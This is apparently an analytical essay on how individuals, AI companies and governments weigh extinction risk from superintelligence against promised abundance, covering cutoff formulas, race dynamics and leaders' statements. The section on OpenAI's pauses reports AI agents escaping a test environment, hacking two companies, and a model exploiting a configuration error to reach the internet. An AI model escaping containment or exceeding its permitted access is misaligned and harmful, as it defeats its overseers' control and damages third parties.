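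The predictions below come from the cutoff formula for someone who has 40 years left to live and values the payment as much as two more years of life.

| What people read about long life | Predicted cutoff |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.8% |
| Only a successful launch can give everyone 1,000 years | 96% |
| A safe treatment already gives everyone 1,000 years | 0.2% |

Real answers would probably be much lower, so the comparison between groups matters more than the exact figures. If the second group accepted more risk than the first, its members would be treating long life as something to gamble for, and if the third group accepted less, its members would be protecting a future they already expected.

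A fourth group could read that people may soon live for 1,000 years, without being told whether this depends on the AI. Advertisements and speeches often omit this detail. If this group answered like the second, people would be assuming that they need the gamble to live that long, and vague promises of long life would tend to make them more tolerant of risk.

Many people might answer zero in every group, which would leave the third group no room to answer lower. A money game would help because most people take some risks with a bonus. Researchers could add a £5 prize to the Lose version of the Extinction Gambling Task. In one form, every player who survived all 100 trials would get the prize. Each gamble would then risk an expected loss of at least 25 pence to gain about 4 pence, so players should never gamble. In the other form, only survivors who had gambled at least five times would get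 the prize. Players should then gamble exactly five times, which gives them a 77% chance of surviving.

If players gambled less than usual in the first form and stopped after five gambles in the second, they would be distinguishing between the two kinds of future. If they gambled more in both, the size of the £5 prize would be making them bolder even when gambling could only lose them the money.

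## How expected benefits enter decisions by companies and governments

A few company leaders and officials decide how much AI risk to take on everyone's behalf, and they may have different things to gain from everyone else. In a survey or a money game, by contrast, the person who states a limit on risk also makes the choice.

### Why a society can run more risk than its members accept

Suppose ten companies can each launch a superintelligence. Nine would refuse at an extinction risk above 5%, and the tenth would accept up to 30%. Their average limit is 7.5%, but if the risk is 20%, the tenth company launches and exposes everyone to that risk. A company with a 5% limit would also launch if it wrongly believed the risk was 4%.

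Developers may also gain more from success than other people do. Suppose that, for everyone, extinction is worth 0 and life without AI is worth 1, while success is worth 2 to anyone who shares fully in it. The developer is certain of a full share. An ordinary person thinks she has a one-in-ten chance of a full share and will otherwise live as before, so success is worth 1.1 to her. Both lose their lives if everyone dies. By the cutoff formula, the developer should accept a risk of up to 50%, and the ordinary person only up to 9%. At a risk of 20%, launching is worth 1.6 to the developer and 0.88 to the ordinary person.

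Counting the developer's gain hardly changes how much risk society should accept. Even if 10,000 people were certain of a full share, success would still be worth an average of 1.1 across eight billion people, and the cutoff would still be 9%.

Money does not easily explain the difference. In Jones's formula with γ = 2, someone who already consumes a thousand times the American average could accept only a 0.014% risk in exchange for unlimited consumption. The billionaires who run AI companies therefore have less reason than almost anyone to gamble for more wealth. If they tolerate more risk, it is probably for other reasons, such as power or a place in history. Haggstrom suspects that glory and ambition motivate Amodei more than commercial incentives do, though he is judging mainly from Amodei's essays. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from his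 Stanford research institute, SIEPR, Jones suggests that AI entrepreneurs may simply be more willing to gamble than the average person.

Governments can also accept more risk than is good for humanity. In Binder's model, a government worried about its own survival would deploy AI at a 9% risk, when humanity should wait until the risk is 1%. The gap could be even wider for a disaster that leaves survivors, because the people who caused it might survive, and a company can't lose more than it owns.

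### When waiting means losing the race

Competition can take away the option of waiting for a safer system. Suppose launching carries a 20% risk of extinction this year and would carry a 10% risk next year. A developer with no rivals would wait, because launching next year is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and launching now is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

With one rival, whoever launches first gets the full share, worth 2, and the loser gets 1.1, the same as the public. If both choose the same year, each has an even chance of being first, so success is worth 1.55 on average. The table shows what each choice is worth to the developer.

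| | Rival waits a year | Rival launches now |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits a year | 1.40 | 0.88 |
| Developer launches now | 1.60 | 1.24 |

Launching now is better for the developer whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both launch now and each gets 1.24, although each would get 1.40 if both waited.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma. In a July 2026 statement, "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies acknowledged that no company can slow down alone. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories include Amodei, and they want the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case it becomes necessary. One signatory, the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao, warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic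 risks.

Developers' incentive to race depends on how much the winner gets. If being first were worth 1.3 instead of 2, two developers who both waited would each expect 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, while one who broke the agreement would expect 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. Both would prefer to wait if they trusted each other to do so. A developer that expected its rival to launch now would still do better to launch too.

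A company that wants to move fast can also use competition as an excuse. It has a reason to exaggerate how close its rivals are, and outsiders can't easily check.

### What company leaders promise

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has discussed the danger and rewards of AI together for more than a decade. In 2015 he told a conference that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. He then announced that he had just funded a new AI safety research venture, which was OpenAI.

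His later statements are much more hopeful. In a June 2025 essay excerpted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), he wrote that faster science and higher productivity would bring "enormous" gains in quality of life. In July 2026 he said AI would be "awesome for the world", a few days after his company disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, according to the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026).

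OpenAI's official position, in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), is more careful. The company looks forward to "widely-distributed abundance" but treats the risks of superintelligence as "potentially catastrophic" and holds that nobody should deploy such a system without being able to "robustly align and control" it. Taken literally, this rejects the trade-off in Jones's models, where enough abundance justifies a substantial risk. But "robustly" could allow a risk of one in a million or one in 100. For AI about as capable as the systems of that time, the company wanted wide use and little new regulation, so in that case the benefits are a reason to move quickly.

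Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, compare AI with electricity in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They credit electricity and related technologies with part of a 23-year rise in average lifespan by the end of the twentieth century. A similar gain from AI would be close to Bostrom's modest case of 20 extra years and far below his 1,400.

They also argue that speed helps safety, because researchers will need AI's help to learn how to control more powerful AI. They expect AI systems to do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Yet they want an international organisation that could help slow development when necessary, because commercial and national competition is "hard to escape". Both arguments can be right, but a company is choosing speed if it acts on the first before the organisation exists.

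Amodei usually presents the benefits as a reason to reduce the risk. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) wrote that risks were "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future. He thought market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, and that effort would make more difference to the risks. If he is right, a company that wants to justify extra risk can count only the benefits that its own work adds or brings sooner. This reasoning applies less well to the industry as a whole, because the other companies that would deliver the benefits are taking risks too.

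Amodei also has a personal reason to want AI to advance quickly. He opens his September 2026 essay on pacing AI, reposted by Mark (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, by predicting that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that would once have been untreatable. His family's experience illustrates the harm from delay in Bostrom's model. But he goes on to discuss the risks of AI and argues for a slower pace.

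In 2024 Amodei wrote that AI companies that talk about the benefits "can come off like propagandists". He was bolder with investors in November 2026. In a clip transcribed in Reece's *Disease relics* (2026), he predicts that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) traces the forecast to a video for Anthropic's planned share sale. His 2024 timeline depended on powerful AI arriving first, as the article notes, but the transcribed clip doesn't include that condition.

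In the same clip, Amodei argues that the company that "gets the risks right" will earn society's permission to build the benefits. Reece, a blogger, finds this the most compelling case for Anthropic he has seen, but he fears that too much gloom will make people distrust every AI company.

Elon Musk predicts the largest economic gains. Fortune (2023) reported that he predicted "universal high income" and a future with "no scarcity of goods or services". He immediately qualified this by comparing AI to a genie that grants wishes. By July 2026 he was telling *The Economist* that money would be irrelevant by 2036, according to Fortune (2026). He presents abundance as the likely outcome and the danger as something that could spoil it, but he doesn't argue that abundance makes the danger worth accepting.

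None of these statements specifies a maximum acceptable risk. The leaders mostly cite the benefits as a reason to make AI safe and to keep building it. Continuing to build it may still mean accepting a large risk, unless they believe their own work lowers that risk.

### What governments and legislators cite

In January 2026, Amodei complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "AI opportunity, not AI risk, is driving many political decisions". "Opportunity" can mean abundance, but politicians also want investment and an advantage over China, and these aims imply different attitudes to delay. A year's pause would postpone a cure for cancer by about a year, and a cure developed in China would save Americans too. But if the aim is to beat China, pausing for a year could mean losing the race.

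US President Donald Trump has appealed more to rivalry in his recent remarks on regulation. In mid-September he dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity, according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), so he was denying the risk rather than accepting it. By early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Two weeks later, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

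Investment gives governments another reason to resist a slowdown. Axios reported in July that about 40% of the American stock market depended on hopes for AI, and that a record third of the country's wealth was in those shares. A pause could damage people's savings within days, whether or not AI would have made them rich. Amodei favours limited rules for now, partly because government action can destroy economic value, but he thinks stronger evidence of danger could justify much more intervention.

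AI's effect on jobs can be a reason to support it or to oppose it. Politicians may want the jobs created by building data centres, but Amodei lists serious economic disruption among AI's risks. Musk's income proposal is a response to unemployment caused by AI, so voters who hear about it also hear that they may lose their jobs.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by his office on November 30, he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use. His main condition, human control, would apply however much wealth an uncontrolled system promised. But according to Business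 Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), he wants international principles before a dedicated British law, so the condition doesn't bind anyone yet.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, in effect setting the acceptable risk from superintelligence at zero, whatever the benefits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the bill's definitions are broad enough to cover existing systems. If so, the bill would also block benefits that don't require superintelligence. Congress hasn't passed it, and in November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

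A weak law doesn't necessarily show that its supporters tolerate much risk. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that safety advocates, including his own company, had concentrated on modest measures such as transparency rules and chip export limits. He thought these weren't enough, but they had "felt like all that was possible".

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work at least three times in 2026. In July, after its AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked two companies, Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause model training. In August the company again paused part of its model work over safety concerns, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported.

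In the third pause, which began in September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company then had teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments, fixed the flaws the agents found and resumed training on October 1. During the pause, it also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for balancing persistence against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

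The pauses are evidence that a leading company will sometimes stop while its rivals continue, but only weak evidence of how much extinction risk it would accept. The third lasted 11 days, far less than the 16 months in Bostrom's main illustration, although his pause comes after someone has built superintelligence. Each pause followed specific misbehaviour or a security problem, and OpenAI would have had reason to stop its agents from breaking into other people's computers even if it had no fear of extinction. It has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

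Several other motives could have played a part:

- Staff were leaving. Andrew Freedman, who runs a safety nonprofit, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the August pause.
- OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. A reputation for safety might attract investors, although slower releases might put them off.
- The company was short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on September 11 that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Halting training could free chips for customers.
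- Political pressure was growing. OpenAI announced the delay of its new model the day before AI executives were due to meet Trump.

The chip shortage probably wasn't the main reason for the September pause, because OpenAI resumed training after fixing security flaws. The other motives are harder to rule out. A long pause that followed no recent incident and clearly lost the company customers to rivals would be much better evidence that it was limiting catastrophic risk for its own sake.

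Anthropic has called for coordination but was less willing to stop by itself. It asked for a global pause mechanism in June, then argued in August that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that the company was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic may be willing to wait if its rivals do, or it may want credit for caution without giving anything up. An offer of a joint slowdown, with inspectors to check compliance, would help show which is true.

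### The votes against data centres

On November 3, 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). People might have voted the same way about a large factory, so the results may not show a public refusal to run AI's risks.

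The voters did not clearly turn down abundance either. If a town refuses a data centre, a developer will probably build it elsewhere, and the town can still use any cure for cancer that the AI discovers. The residents avoid the noise and higher bills while keeping almost all of AI's wider benefits and almost all of their exposure to extinction risk. A local vote therefore reveals very little about how they view either the benefits or the risk. Researchers could learn more by comparing these votes with votes on other industrial sites, or by asking voters whether they would still object if the data centre used no local water and lowered their bills.

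Few voters may have had extinction in mind, but their votes could still affect the risk. If enough towns refuse, building AI will take longer and cost more.

### Who will share in the abundance

In the example above, the ordinary person's limit was 9% because she expected only a one-in-ten chance of a full share. If that chance rose to one in two, success would be worth 1.5 to her and her limit would be 33%. With a guaranteed share, her limit would be 50%, the same as the developer's. Doubts about whether the benefits will be shared, which most Americans have, can therefore cancel most of the effect of a large promised benefit.

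Company leaders seem to understand the problem. Altman and Pachocki write that the future can't be good if a few institutions control most of the "upside". Musk's promise of a high income for everyone responds to the same worry. But Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone “universal high income”* points out how much he stands to earn if his robots replace human workers. His promise doesn't bind future governments or the other owners of the machines, and people whose work nobody needs may have little power to enforce it.

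A law passed before the launch would be more credible. Guaranteeing everyone a share could make the public more willing to take the gamble, but a heavy tax on the winner could make developers less eager to race. In the earlier example, cutting the value of first place from 2 to 1.3 was enough to make two developers who trusted each other wait.

Public doubts that AI's benefits will be widely shared do much less to weaken the argument that a country must stay ahead of its rivals. A government that wants to stay ahead of China can gain from a successful AI even if most of its citizens get almost nothing, so it may keep taking the risk until voters punish it for doing so.
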